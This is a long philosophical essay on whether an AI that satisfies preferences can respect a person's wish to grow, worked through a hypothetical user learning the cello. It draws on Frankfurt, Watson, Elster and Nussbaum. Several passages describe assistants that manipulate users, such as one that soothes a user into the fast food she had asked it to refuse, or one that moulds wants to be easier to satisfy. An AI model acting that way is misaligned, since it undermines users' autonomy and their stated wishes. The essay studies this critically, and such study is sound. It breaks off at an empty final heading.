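# Can an AI honour people's wish to grow if serving them changes that wish?

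## The argument: serving the wish to grow may weaken it

A preference-satisfying AI aims to bring about what the people it serves want. Much work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, starts from some version of that aim. Critics worry that if it succeeded, people who could have what they wanted without effort might stop developing. They would be safe and comfortable, but no wiser or more capable a century later.

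Most people want to become better than they are as well as to be comfortable, so a machine that served every want would have to serve this one too. But this reply depends on the wish to become better staying fixed, and wants change with the way people live. If a life of ease erodes that wish, the machine may eventually have no such wish left to honour.

### Preferences, reward functions and a cello

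In everyday speech, a preference is a liking for one thing over another, such as tea over coffee. AI researchers use the word more broadly. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) describes human objectives as preferences among "lotteries over complete futures". A lottery here is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. In this sense, people can have preferences about how their whole lives might go, including what sort of person they become.

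*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, also by Russell, sets out the aim of satisfying preferences in three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Behaviour here includes choices, commands, requests and inaction. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the wider family of such views "preferentist". Among other criticisms, they say nobody has made clear what alignment with a person means once that person's preferences change.

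Researchers represent preferences with a reward function, a rule that gives each action and its result a number for how a person evaluates them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write this number as R(s, a, s′), where a is the action taken in situation s and s′ is the situation that results. The system then looks for the way of acting with the highest expected total over all the steps it plans for. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing alignment methods generally use one fixed reward function, though their own models let it change.

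Suppose Ruth enjoys easy evenings, wants to learn the cello, and wants to keep caring about learning. Her liking for easy evenings and her wish to play are first-order desires, which are for something other than a desire. Her wish to keep caring about learning is a second-order desire, which is about her own desires. Harry Frankfurt made this distinction prominent in modern philosophy. Muehlhauser and Helm give everyday examples in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012): Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and Ryan, who no longer desires his wife after a brain injury, wishes he did.

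Ruth's second-order desire is an example of the wish to grow, which is the higher-order desire (second-order or above) to become more capable, wiser or better, including in what one wants.

In the evenings, Ruth's AI assistant can coach her on the cello by setting exercises, listening to her play and having her repeat the bar she keeps getting wrong. Or it can make her comfortable by ordering dinner, putting on a good recording of another cellist and chatting pleasantly with her until bedtime.

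A reward function would settle the matter by adding up scores. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant must choose one course for the next three hundred evenings. A comfortable evening scores 3 and an evening of practice scores 1, because scales are dull, so comfort totals 900 and practice 300. But Ruth also assigns 500 to being able to play at the end and 400 to still being someone who cares about learning. If practice secures both and comfort neither, practice totals 1,200, and an assistant that maximises Ruth's total will coach her to practise.

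### The fear, and the reply to it

People feared a comfortable standstill long before AI existed. E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* appeared in 1909, and Russell reads it as a picture of one possible future, in which people become lotus eaters who grow feebler as machines take over the running of civilisation. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at, cites another story, *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect human life and prevent pain and distress but sacrifice human liberty to do so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, calls the underlying condition "post-instrumentality", a state in which practical ends no longer require human effort. If the arrival of superintelligence goes well, human labour becomes obsolete and people enter this state.

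A smaller version of the worry applies to the chatbots people use now. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of answers and choices between pairs of answers. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that these signals capture satisfaction in the moment and miss effects that build up over months or years. A system that completes a task instantly makes hard work feel easy, and so takes away the effort by which people learn and keep their skills.

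Too much fidelity to a person's values may stop her growing, just as too much comfort can. An assistant that learns Ruth's values from her past, and then acts on them consistently and persuasively, may keep drawing her back towards them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, warn that a system which anchors people to their present values could prevent the experiences through which they grow. They also model a society whose norms depend on its members' values. In that model, anchoring slows change in both the people and the norms, which they call "double stagnation".

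The reply from higher-order desires is that a preference-satisfying AI would not halt human development, because people want to develop and the AI would serve that want. Ruth's 400 points for remaining a person who cares about learning are as much a part of her preferences as her liking for a quiet evening. An AI that ignored them would satisfy her preferences badly, and the remedy would be to satisfy them more completely.

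The ideas behind this reply have been in the AI ethics literature for two decades. Yudkowsky observed that people may want things they do not want to want, and held that a well-designed AI should take account of "our wish to be better people". Muehlhauser and Helm proposed serving the values people would have if they knew more and "had more of the desires we want to have". They saw one advantage in letting moral progress continue, whereas a fixed list of values would freeze it when the programmers wrote the list. Both proposals require the AI to work out what people would want under better conditions. The reply from higher-order desires is simpler because it relies on a desire that people like Ruth already have.

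The reply is attractive largely because nobody has to decide for Ruth what a good life is. Denton and colleagues want AI developers to attend to long-term well-being, but they concede that this raises the problem of paternalism, because what people prefer may conflict with what is supposedly good for them, and standards of well-being differ between cultures. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also argues that AI systems should go beyond satisfying preferences to support human flourishing and treat users as people whose needs and values change. On the reply's account, the assistant sends Ruth back to her scales because, all things considered, she wants it to, which offers hope of growth without paternalism.

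Russell doubts that a similar hope will last. People may say now that an enfeebled future is undesirable, and the machines may agree and stand back so that humanity has to exert itself. But "exertion is tiring", Russell adds, and people may choose to build machines that are a little more helpful than they ought to be. In Russell's account, people make this choice while they still disapprove of the outcome. The objection to the reply from higher-order desires supposes that the disapproval may also fade.

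### The objection in four premises

1. The reply protects human growth only while people have the wish to grow.
2. Sustained comfort weakens that wish.
3. A preference-satisfying AI would cause this weakening or let it happen.
4. Once the wish is gone, nothing in the person's preferences tells the AI to restore it.

Conclusion: following the reply removes what the reply relies on.

The opening premise follows from what the reply says, and no experiment bears on it. In the reply, the assistant's only reason to favour Ruth's growth is that she wants to grow. One could argue instead that growth is good whether or not anyone wants it, but that is a different defence, and it loses the advantage of leaving the judgement to Ruth. The invented numbers show how the assistant's choice depends on her wish. If we remove the 400 points for caring about learning, keep everything else the same, and have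 the assistant plan another three hundred evenings, coaching scores 800 and comfort scores 900. The assistant therefore chooses comfort and orders dinner, even though Ruth would still quite like to play the cello.

The objection depends on the claim that months or years of comfort weaken the wish to grow. This is an empirical claim about human psychology, and it could turn out to be false. One idle evening plainly does not change what Ruth cares about. The objection also requires the wish itself to weaken, and a loss of skill does not show that. Many of the harms that Denton and colleagues collect are losses of ability, such as weaker recall, weaker critical thinking, and expertise that fades when people hand over the work. Ruth's fingers could stiffen in the same way while her wish to learn stayed as strong as ever, or grew stronger out of frustration.

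The third premise concerns incentives, or what a system gains by acting one way rather than another. It has two branches, and in the more alarming one the AI itself would cause the wish to weaken. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than continually encouraging better habits, so the assistant soothes her and goes along with the fast food. Alice ends up sincerely satisfied. An assistant trained this way could do the same to Ruth by telling her kindly, whenever she looks at the cello case, how tired she must be.

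An AI could weaken the wish to grow without malice or a malfunction. Easy wants yield more satisfaction than hard ones, so an AI can increase satisfaction by making people's wants easier to satisfy. Russell raises the same possibility, that a machine might gradually mould a person's preferences until they were easier to satisfy, and notes that culture and propaganda already mould people to suit those in power. Muehlhauser and Helm give an extreme example, in which a sufficiently powerful machine with the goal of maximising the satisfaction of desires might do best by rewiring people's brains so that they felt fully satisfied lying on the ground.

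An assistant could also let Ruth's wish to grow weaken without having any tendency to steer her. It could answer each evening's request as it came, and on most evenings a tired person asks for dinner and a recording. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems help shape what people attend to, value and come to want, and that this becomes unavoidable as the systems grow more capable, personal and persistent. If so, an assistant that merely complies also affects Ruth's wishes, whether or not anyone designed it to.

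A defender of the reply can point out that Ruth's preferences on the first evening include those 400 points, so a far-sighted assistant that counted them would see the danger to her wish and guard against it. The third premise therefore has to be true of the systems people would actually build, or of some feature that preference-satisfying systems share. The objection covers only the systems to which the reason for that premise applies.

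The last premise seems obviously true. If Ruth no longer wishes to grow, her preferences contain no instruction to bring the wish back. Ryan has lost a desire but wishes he still had it, so a machine that served him would have a reason to help him recover it. Ruth, at the end of the process, has lost both her interest in learning and her wish to grow, so she does not mind that she no longer cares about learning. Yudkowsky discusses people who are in something like this position from the start. Six-month-old infants have no wish to become human adults; that goal comes from their parents and their genes. A machine that served only each infant's own will might turn it into something that was no longer developing into an adult. Yudkowsky would let the wishes of the rest of humanity count in such a case, so the instruction missing from the infant's own will could come from other people.

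The instruction to restore the wish might also come from the individual's past. Ruth once wished to remain a person who cares about learning, and the assistant may have a record of it. The claim that nothing in her preferences calls for the wish to return assumes that only her present preferences count, and facts about Ruth cannot settle that question of value. Russell asks whether a machine should try to help the human of 2022, the human of 2035, or some average of the two when preferences change over time. In the *Odyssey*, the sailors who eat the lotus lose their wish to go home, and Odysseus drags them weeping back to the ships because he goes by what they wanted before they ate. An assistant that considered only their later wishes would have left them behind.

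If all four premises hold, the reply is true when someone first gives it but becomes less true as the AI goes on serving people. In the first year, the assistant may correctly judge that Ruth wants to grow, and some years later it may correctly judge that she no longer does.

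## What a higher-order desire is, and why it might have authority

In the invented sums for Ruth's three hundred evenings, her wish to remain someone who cares about learning was worth 400 points, on the same scale as dinner and a good recording. Some philosophers would object to the shared scale because they think a desire about one's own desires shows which of them a person really endorses, so it should settle conflicts among them instead of being weighed against them. If they are right, the reply from higher-order desires is stronger than the sums suggest, because no number of pleasant evenings could outweigh Ruth's wish to grow.

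### Frankfurt's three addicts

The best-known version of this idea comes from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Other animals have desires, and some seem to deliberate about what to do. Frankfurt argued that persons differ because they can also want to have certain desires, or want to be rid of them.

A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and believes he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to feel a real desire for the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he can't. Frankfurt therefore uses a separate term, second-order volition, for wanting a particular desire to move you to act. A man has a second-order volition if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be what moves him. He must already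 have some desire to concentrate, and if another desire moves him instead when the time comes, he doesn't get what he wanted.

Ruth could be in the physician's position. She might like the idea of being a person who longs to play, and be content to feel a pang when she sees the cello case while waiting for dinner. An assistant could satisfy that wish by mentioning the cello now and then. The reply depends on Ruth having a stronger wish, that her interest in learning move her to act.

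Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on. Animals and small children are wantons, perhaps some adults are too, and most adults sometimes act wantonly.

Three drug addicts with the same irresistible physical addiction illustrate the differences. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When he gives in, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own has moved him. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he does not care which one wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew his craving if it began to fade. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he approved of it. But Frankfurt says he takes the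 drug freely, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

In a bad week Ruth resembles the unwilling addict, though an armchair is easier to resist than a drug. If the objection is right about what comfort does, she could become like either of the other two addicts. She might stop asking which of her desires she should act on, or she might come to approve of her easy evenings and protect them from interruption.

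### Watson's objection, and wholeheartedness

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, pointed out that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so bringing them into a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". Ruth wants to rest, wants to practise, and wants the wish to practise to win. Frankfurt has to explain why being about the first two desires gives the third any authority over them. Ruth might not care whether her second-order volition prevails, in which case she is a wanton one level up. If a third-order desire has to support it, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

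Frankfurt anticipated this regress. In the 1971 essay, he wrote that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate can say that no further question arises about whether he wants to want this. Watson thought the answer arbitrary, since refusing to go any higher does not explain what is special about the level where one stops. And if commitment is what gives a desire its authority, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, and the second-order desire becomes unnecessary.

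Watson argued that a desire's authority comes from the person's values, which are the ends she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as part of a good and defensible life. People can want things they don't value. A woman may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, but neither thinks the act would be even slightly good. On this view, Ruth's wish to practise has authority because she judges learning to be worthwhile. Her second-order volition follows from that judgement and adds no authority of its own.

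Watson warns that attitudes picked up in childhood can pass for values. Someone brought up to think divorce is wicked may still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying married. If Ruth's parents scolded her whenever she sat down, her guilt about the cello may be similar. She would have a desire about her desires, but on Watson's account it would carry no special weight. An assistant that coached her because she felt guilty would be acting on an attitude she was taught rather than on something she values.

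Frankfurt returned to the regress in *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988), arguing that stopping it need not be arbitrary, just as it is not arbitrary to stop checking a sum once you are confident of the answer. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's interest moved over the years from the relation between first-order desires and higher-order volitions to the relations among higher-order attitudes, and to whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of them. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt explained wholeheartedness as being satisfied with one's desires, which means having no active tendency to change them. The regress stops because being satisfied is not a further desire that needs endorsement.

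In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters doubts that this series of new notions solved the problem. One difficulty that matters a good deal for Ruth is that people may have no urge to change either because they have thought the matter through or because they are tired of thinking about it. Frankfurt accepted both. In lectures published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), he says that people make their attitudes their own by consenting to them, even "in weary resignation". A pleasant enough evening might produce that kind of consent without changing anyone's mind.

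Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, reject wholeheartedness as an ideal because being of two minds sometimes makes a person's life go better. This may be true of Ruth in her first year. She is torn most evenings, which is unpleasant, but while she is torn she might still play the cello. An assistant that soothed her until the conflict went away would make her more wholehearted but less likely to play.

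### Four things Ruth might mean by wanting to grow

Ruth could mean at least four different things by "wanting to grow," and an assistant would have to serve each one differently.

Ruth may simply want a skill. "I want to play the cello" is a first-order desire, and coaching satisfies it. It is a sound reason to practise while it lasts, but if she loses interest in the cello, no other desire of hers is frustrated. Nor does it strictly require her to develop, since a future device that gave her the skill overnight would also satisfy it.

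Ruth may want to have different desires. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call a preference about one's preferences a "meta-preference", and they distinguish two cases. A person can enjoy a film as a guilty pleasure, wishing she didn't enjoy it, without wanting to stop enjoying such films in future. One of the two researchers, however, dislikes mushrooms and would like to come to like them, so as not to miss out on a whole branch of cooking. If Ruth's easy evenings are only a guilty pleasure, the assistant has no instruction to change anything. The reply works only if she feels about practice as that researcher feels about mushrooms. Even then, the direction of the wish matters, since some people want to want less, and an assistant that helped them towards contentment would also be honouring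 a second-order desire.

Ruth may care how her desires change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call this a preference-change preference. It concerns how a preference forms, whatever the preference turns out to be. Most people, for instance, welcome learning but reject hidden manipulation. Ruth might be happy for a teacher, or a year of playing, to change her taste in music, but indignant if she found that her assistant had talked her out of the cello by remarking every evening on how tired she looked. A woman with no wish to grow could hold this preference just as firmly. It supports the reply by giving the assistant a reason, based on what Ruth herself wants, not to wear down her other wishes by means she would reject.

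Or she may aspire, which in the philosopher Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) means trying to acquire a value that one cannot yet fully appreciate. A student who takes a music class in the hope of coming to love classical music knows that she has, as yet, a poor idea of what there is to love in it. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic" because, in acting on them, she looks ahead to a better grasp of the value than she has now. An ambitious person, by contrast, already understands the worth of what she is after, such as a good grade in the class.

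Suppose Ruth finds Bach's cello suites pleasant as background music but suspects that she is missing most of what is in them. She practises partly to become someone who can hear it. A reward function would record her present evaluation of the suites, which she expects to turn out wrong. The assistant can act on her suspicion that there is something valuable to hear, but it cannot learn from her present preferences how valuable it is. It also cannot aspire for her, because on Callard's account a person acquires a new value through her own efforts to appreciate it.

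The reply needs more than Ruth's desire for a skill, because satisfying that desire gets her a lesson but leaves open whether she will still care about learning next year. It needs at least a second-order volition that points towards growth. A preference-change preference would help protect that volition, but only against influences she would object to. If growth includes becoming wiser or wanting better things, the reply also needs aspiration, because Ruth cannot list in advance what a wiser Ruth would want. This is awkward for defenders of the reply, because they rely most on aspiration in the cases where a preference-satisfying AI has the least guidance.

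### How much the wish should count

Franklin and colleagues think any account of the ethics of preference change needs meta-preferences, but they caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strongly held first-order preference. If second-order desires had absolute authority, an assistant would follow Ruth's wish to grow however faint it became. Many people mildly wish they were the kind of person who studies before breakfast, but they would not want a machine to get them up at five.

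This caution weakens the reply, because a wish that has to compete on strength can lose long before it disappears. In the invented figures, coaching scored 100 points less than comfort when the wish counted for nothing. So once the wish has shrunk from 400 points to 100, the two options tie, and if it shrinks any further, the assistant will order dinner even though Ruth still sincerely wants to grow.

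Ruth's liking for comfort may also have a better claim than the hierarchical picture allows. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) contains the objection that this kind of account confuses the desires that are a person's own with those that ought to be. An alcoholic may sincerely wish that her desire to drink would never move her, but that desire may still be a central part of who she is. People cannot disown a trait just by disapproving of it. Ruth's love of a quiet evening may be as much a part of her as her wish to improve. If so, an assistant that set it aside to serve the "real" Ruth would be serving only part of who she is.

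Some philosophers see no need for a hierarchy, at least when the question is what makes a person's life go well. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, is inclined to count first-order and second-order desires alike. He instead distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from merely being disposed to pursue it. Suppose a smoker who has resolved to quit spends a month fighting constant cravings. At every moment he gets what he most wants, which is not to smoke, yet it is plainly a bad month for him. On Heathwood's account, he was disposed to avoid cigarettes but not attracted to avoiding them. Ruth could likewise spend three hundred evenings practising without being drawn to it. If the prospect of growing appeals to her, honouring the wish is good for her in itself, but if she practises only because she feels she ought to, any benefit has to come later.

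Another way to respect Ruth's wish to grow is to ask what she would want under better conditions. Theorists in several fields define idealised preferences as those a person would have after rational reflection, with full information, no pressure and enough time. Yudkowsky's proposal and that of Muehlhauser and Helm are of this kind. Franklin and colleagues argue that an assistant using this approach would still depend on Ruth's actual second-order desires, because the choice of conditions is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the heat of life rather than in calm reflection, and they would pick different conditions. Ruth might too, if she had come to trust only her most relaxed moods. A theorist could fix the conditions without consulting her, on the ground that informed judgements are better whoever makes them. But then somebody is again deciding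 on Ruth's behalf, and the appeal of idealisation was that nobody had to.

### When comfort has rearranged the desires

Some years later, Ruth might enjoy her evenings, approve of enjoying them, and feel no pull to live differently. Frankfurt's test concerns only how a person's desires fit together at present, and hers would fit perfectly. She would even be better placed than the willing addict, because no craving would overpower her if she changed her mind. She would be free to do what she wants and to have the desires she wants to have. Frankfurt wrote in 1971 that such a person has "all the freedom it is possible to desire".

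Ruth could have reached this state without anyone tampering with her. When someone's conduct conflicts with their second-order volitions, the obvious remedy is to change the conduct, but *It's Easy Being Free* points out that they can also revise the volitions to match it. Revising the volitions may even be more rational, since they probably respond better to reasons than cravings do. There is also evidence that people readily change how they see themselves to escape this kind of conflict. Jon Elster describes a related adjustment in people who stop wanting what they cannot have. After a winter of skipped practice, Ruth may find it easier to decide that she was never really a musical person than to start practising again.

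On the other side, some evidence suggests that meta-preferences are stable. Ashton and Franklin, following the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, hold that they change less easily than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant on the corner may change what a person wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, and it may take something like a chronic illness to change that wish. But they also note that a recommender system, software that chooses what to show people, could change its users' meta-preferences. It could then change their ordinary preferences without breaking the rules designed to restrain it. They leave open how hard this would be.

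Defenders of historical accounts of autonomy, meaning a person's government of her own life, conclude that it depends on how her desires arose as well as how well they fit together. In a well-known case from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and has chosen to give her life to it. Her colleague Beth has wider interests and publishes less. Their dean has brainwashers secretly give Beth a set of values just like Ann's, and she wakes up devoted to philosophy and pleased about it. The two now have the same arrangement of desires, so they must both pass or both fail any test of that arrangement alone. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her with values she cannot shed. His judgment would be different if Beth had arranged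 the procedure herself.

John Christman argues in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may have impaired her ability to reflect.

Both conditions work best where the assistant has steered Ruth. Suppose it spent years kindly telling her how tired she must be. In the first year she would have objected had she noticed, so Christman's condition fails, and Mele could say that the assistant bypassed her judgement. The case is much harder if the assistant only brought what she asked for, because she knew what she was asking for each evening and nothing bypassed her judgement. In the first year she might have objected to the whole course of events if someone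 had described it to her, but she could not have attended to it as a process while it was still one dinner at a time. Asking her now is no better, because she would judge her history by the values it gave her, and she may well be grateful for it. Watson noticed that a strong desire can temporarily influence a person's evaluations, which she regrets once she calms down. Ruth may never be without her comfort long enough to look back in that way.

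Structuralists, who hold that only the present arrangement of a person's attitudes counts, can answer that everyone's values have causes they did not choose. A teacher at Pomona College, in course notes on Frankfurt's essay, asks what we should say if a person's desires are in harmony because of her upbringing. The structuralist can reply that this is true of most people we call autonomous. In the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to cause them. He says it matters whether they take responsibility for their character, not how they came by it. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, he applies the point to manipulation. If someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict, that person and the addict may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches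 at the same moment may each be fully responsible for a light coming on.

So a structuralist can blame the makers of a manipulative assistant and still hold that Ruth's contentment is now her own. On that view, the assistant that orders dinner in later years is doing what Ruth really wants, and it has no more reason to act on her old wish to grow than on any other wish she has given up. If the historical accounts are right and her contentment came about in the wrong way, the assistant has a reason to discount it, but doing so does not bring back her wish to grow.

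## Adaptive preferences: wants that adjust to circumstances

Ruth's wish to grow may have faded over several years of pleasant evenings, with nobody steering her. Philosophers and economists call something close to this an adaptive preference, meaning one that has adjusted to a person's circumstances by a process the person did not choose or notice. They developed the idea with poor and oppressed people in mind, and Ruth is neither, so it may not fit her.

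### The fox and the grapes

The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, whose model in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the hungry fox in La Fontaine's fable. The fox can't reach a bunch of ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. In the title chapter, *Sour grapes* (reissued in 2016), Elster uses the fox to argue against utilitarians who judge a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. They would see no loss in keeping the grapes from a fox who thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is sure he will never get them, so his preferences are a poor justification for keeping them from him.

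In a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, Richard Holton calls the fable a slightly inaccurate illustration because the fox is mistaken about the grapes. A fox that just stopped wanting them would be making no mistake and would have what it wanted. Holton finds two objections to utilitarianism in Elster's discussion. One is that the fox would still have been better off with the grapes. The other is that if people's wants adapt without limit, every policy ends up satisfying them, and the theory gives no guidance. An AI that aims to satisfy preferences could have the same problem. If Ruth would grow fond of whichever evenings she got, aiming to satisfy her would not help the assistant choose between ordering dinner and opening the cello case.

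Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* lists the processes that Elster does not count as adaptation. One is learning from experience, which is likely to change a person's wants lastingly. Adaptive preferences shift with circumstances, so a person may prefer the city while living there and the country after moving out. Another is precommitment, in which people deliberately narrow their own options, as Ulysses did when he ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast. In character planning, people deliberately reshape their wants, like a Stoic who trains himself to want only what he can have. Elster also excludes wishful thinking, which changes how a person sees her situation but not what she wants, and desires that somebody else has deliberately planted. He reserves the term for changes that a blind psychological drive causes without the person's awareness.

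So if somebody designed Ruth's assistant to talk her out of the cello, Elster would call the result manipulation. Adaptive preference is a better candidate for the other case in the objection's third premise, where the assistant only brings her what she asks for.

The line between adaptation and character planning matters because Elster thinks only adaptation threatens a person's autonomy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster draws this line in several ways, none of which works. An unconscious process isn't necessarily adaptation, because people get hungry and sleepy without planning to. A préference shaped by a higher-order preference isn't necessarily the result of character planning either. Colburn borrows Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife, brought up to be obedient, who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she didn't have such disobedient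 desires. Her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to the few choices open to her.

Colburn's own test is whether the influence on a person is covert, meaning that it explains her preference only while it stays hidden from her. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and people in the audience start wanting some. They believe they want it because ice cream is nice. Anyone who learned the real explanation would have to find another reason for wanting it or disown the desire. Similarly, the fox could not go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew that he thought so only because they hung too high.

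### Contentment with too little

Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen use adaptive preferences to argue that satisfaction is a bad measure of how people's lives are going. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, a public health institute surveyed an area near Calcutta. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent. Only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows tended to be worse fed and in worse health. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) points out that a government that went by satisfaction would have given the widowers priority for healthcare.

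Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves malnourished, since they knew no other way of living. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. They were far more discontented than before, but would not have chosen to go back.

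Unlike the fox, these women had never given anything up. Sen counts lifelong habituation of this kind as adaptation, which makes his idea wider than Elster's. Nussbaum thinks Elster's idea is already too wide in another respect. Children who long to fly, or to be the best opera singer in the world, usually drop the wish when they see it is hopeless, and they are probably better off. She attributes Elster's suspicion of such adjustments to a "romantic preference for striving and yearning". For her, an adjustment is deplorable when people stop wanting something they have a right to, such as clean water or equal treatment. Identifying those adjustments requires a theory of which goods are central to a human life, which a description of the psychological process can't supply.

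The remark about striving applies to anyone who worries about Ruth. It is hard to say what right she has stopped claiming. Nussbaum's political goal is for people to have certain capabilities, meaning the ability to do and be certain things, and she leaves it to them whether to use them. Ruth could take up the cello tomorrow, so on this approach there is cause for complaint only if she loses the ability itself. Nussbaum also cites John Stuart Mill's view that mental powers, like physical ones, develop only with use, which suggests that Ruth might lose it.

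Some of the classic cases may not involve changed preferences at all. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, discusses Vasanti, a woman in Nussbaum's book who stayed for years with an abusive husband because she thought abuse was part of a woman's lot. She never came to like it. Breakey calls this resignation, meaning that Vasanti still wanted something better but no longer treated that want as a reason to act. Ruth may be resigned too. If she has merely concluded that she will never play well, she still wishes to grow, and an assistant that looked beyond her nightly requests could find that wish and serve it. The objection would then not apply to her.

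### Contentment with plenty

In the classic cases, people have few options and their wants shrink to match. Ruth has more options than before. She still has her cello and has a patient teacher available at any hour, so if she no longer wants to play, she can't be adjusting to the lack of a cello. Her case therefore lacks the core element of the usual definition. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, calls a preference adaptive if someone has it precisely because the favoured option is available and the other one isn't.

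The motive Elster gives for adaptation is largely missing too. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes his kind of adaptation as a reaction to the pain of desires one can't fulfil. Ruth did feel torn on many evenings, but she could have ended that by practising. She also passes a test for ruling out adaptation that Nussbaum quotes from Elster. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it and is free not to, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. Ruth is free to spend the evening in her armchair and free not to, so by this test her preference for the armchair isn't adaptive, however it came about.

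Her case does share other features of adaptive preferences. Her wish changed without her choosing or noticing it, and the change followed her circumstances rather than any discovery about the cello. It may also be reversible. If the assistant broke down for a summer, at first she would probably miss her dinners, since, as Nussbaum remarks, people who are used to pampering can be unusually discontented when it stops. But if by August she was longing to play, the original change would look more like the shift in preferences that comes from moving from the city to the country than like the result of learning something. If the longing didn't return, that would prove little, because disuse might end a desire permanently.

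The wish could have faded from disuse, much as people lose interest in a friend they have stopped seeing, or because what Ruth wished for no longer seemed necessary. She may have taken up the cello partly to have music in the house. The assistant now provides better music than she ever could, and to that extent it is sensible for her to give up practice, because she has what she wanted. But her wish to remain someone who cares about learning was never a means to having music, so this can't explain why she lost it.

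Ruth may resemble the fox in one respect, though. In Bostrom's post-instrumental condition, people can still do almost anything except be needed. Perhaps Ruth once hoped that her playing would matter to someone who had no better music to listen to. If she sees that this is now impossible and decides that being needed was never worth much, her reasoning is sour grapes, like the fox's.

A definition that covers both hunger and comfort has to drop the requirement that something be out of reach and keep the part about process. A preference would then be adaptive if it formed or changed in response to what a person's circumstances made easy, hard or impossible, through a process she neither chose nor noticed, and without her finding any new reason to think its object better or worse. Including "formed" lets the definition cover the women of Andhra Pradesh, and including "easy" lets it cover Ruth.

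This definition is wide enough to cover many other preferences. Pettigrew notes the common observation that almost everyone forms nearly all their preferences in response to their situation, and that even the most privileged people choose from restricted options. Calling Ruth's contentment adaptive in this sense only describes how it arose, so anyone who wants to discount it needs a further reason. Pettigrew discusses one from David Enoch, who holds that people lack autonomy when they act on adaptive preferences that injustice helped to shape. But it is hard to see who has wronged Ruth by making her comfortable. Enoch doesn't say that only injustice can undermine a preference, so his proposal doesn't settle her case.

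Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's proposal is circular. He imagines a society that gives its members exactly the wants it will satisfy, all of them moderate and none irrational. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether those wants are adaptive in the bad way, and on Enoch's account that depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may then be no fact of the matter. A world of AI assistants that satisfy people's preferences could be such a society.

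Much of this literature also makes an assumption that may not hold for Ruth. *Beyond Adaptive Preferences* (2021), an article on why women are sometimes complicit in their own subordination, describes the dominant view as assuming that people naturally move towards flourishing unless something imposed on them prevents it. The article questions whether impositions explain every case. If the same doubt applies to Ruth, her wish to grow may have weakened because nobody sustained it, rather than because comfort drew her away from it.

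### In defence of people who have adapted

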